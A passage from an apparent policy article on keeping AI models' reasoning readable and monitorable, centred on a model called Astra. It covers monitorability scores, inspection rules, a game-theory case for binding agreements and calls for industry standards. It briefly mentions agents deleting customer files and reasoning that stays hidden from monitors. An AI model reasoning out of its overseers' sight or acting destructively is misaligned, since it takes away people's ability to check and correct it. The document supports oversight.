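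Developers may also recover some of what they give up by keeping to the limit. Pachocki expects progress in AI to depend increasingly on how far developers can trust their monitoring. If so, a company that gave up readable reasoning to save computing power might have to hold its models back because it no longer knew what they would do. *Astra is hard to monitor* adds that customers and the developer itself would be reluctant to use a system that had become unreliable and that nobody could monitor.

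This incentive is strong when hidden failures hurt the developer quickly, as when an agent deletes a customer's files, but weak when the harm falls on others or takes years to appear. People most need to understand what an AI is doing in the latter cases.

### A rule that somebody can check

Regulators could limit a model's design or what it does in tests. A rule about design might cap depth. A developer can state a model's depth in a sentence, as Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4 shows, and an inspector with access to the model could check it. But if OpenAI is right about Astra, a model can become much better at unwritten reasoning without exceeding such a cap.

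A rule about test results comes closer to what matters. Guan and colleagues have published code that turns their test results into a monitorability score, so a law or an agreement could set a minimum score. It could also set a maximum on what a model can do without writing out its reasoning, which the AI Security Institute has measured for Astra. These measurements are not yet reliable enough to decide whether a company may sell a product. The institute warned that its figure for Astra might be too high because the training data may have included some of the test problems. Outsiders can't repeat the test because OpenAI does not offer the public a version of Astra that answers without reasoning first.

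Both kinds of test also fail to measure whether people understand the model. To test this, an inspector might show trained reviewers 200 of the model's decisions, with the reasoning, and require them to explain 95% correctly. A model whose true rate was 95% would usually score between 92% and 98% by chance, so a developer that could repeat the test until the model passed would need only a few attempts. The rule would have to fix the number of attempts and let someone other than the developer choose the decisions.

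Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, thought the argument over Astra showed why outside inspection is necessary. People were disputing technical claims on social media with almost no facts about the model. He compared this to arguing online about a company's finances when auditors could examine the accounts. Inspection would also catch honest mistakes, such as when OpenAI accidentally graded chains of thought, against its own policy.

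### Binding the competition

Suppose two companies would each earn £10 billion if both kept their models' reasoning readable. If only one drops this limit, it earns £14 billion and the other earns £4 billion. If both drop it, they earn £8 billion each. Each company gains £4 billion by dropping the limit, whatever the other does, so both drop it and each earns £2 billion less than if both had kept it.

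A penalty changes this if companies expect to lose more than £4 billion by breaking the rule. With a fine of £20 billion and a one-in-four chance of getting caught, the expected loss is £5 billion, and each company does better to comply. If inspectors would notice only one violation in ten, the expected loss is £2 billion, which is too little to deter them. Violations of a vague limit are harder to detect, so the limit is hard to enforce even when every company has agreed to it.

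People on different sides of the Astra dispute agreed that a common rule was needed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard and said it would take careful technical specifications as well as political will. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that agreeing on shared bounds for monitorability should be in everyone's interest. Pachocki told reporters that OpenAI had been discussing possible concrete standards with outside organisations.

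Pachocki's essay goes further and calls for widely mandated safety bars that AI systems must meet before development continues. Outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them. In the meantime, he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. He also wants governments to make international coordination a top priority. Without it, a company under a strict national rule could still lose to a foreign competitor.

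A shared slowdown would also let companies take time to understand the research without falling behind their competitors. The company whose staff spent 36 days reading a year's worth of AI research fell behind only because its competitor did not wait.
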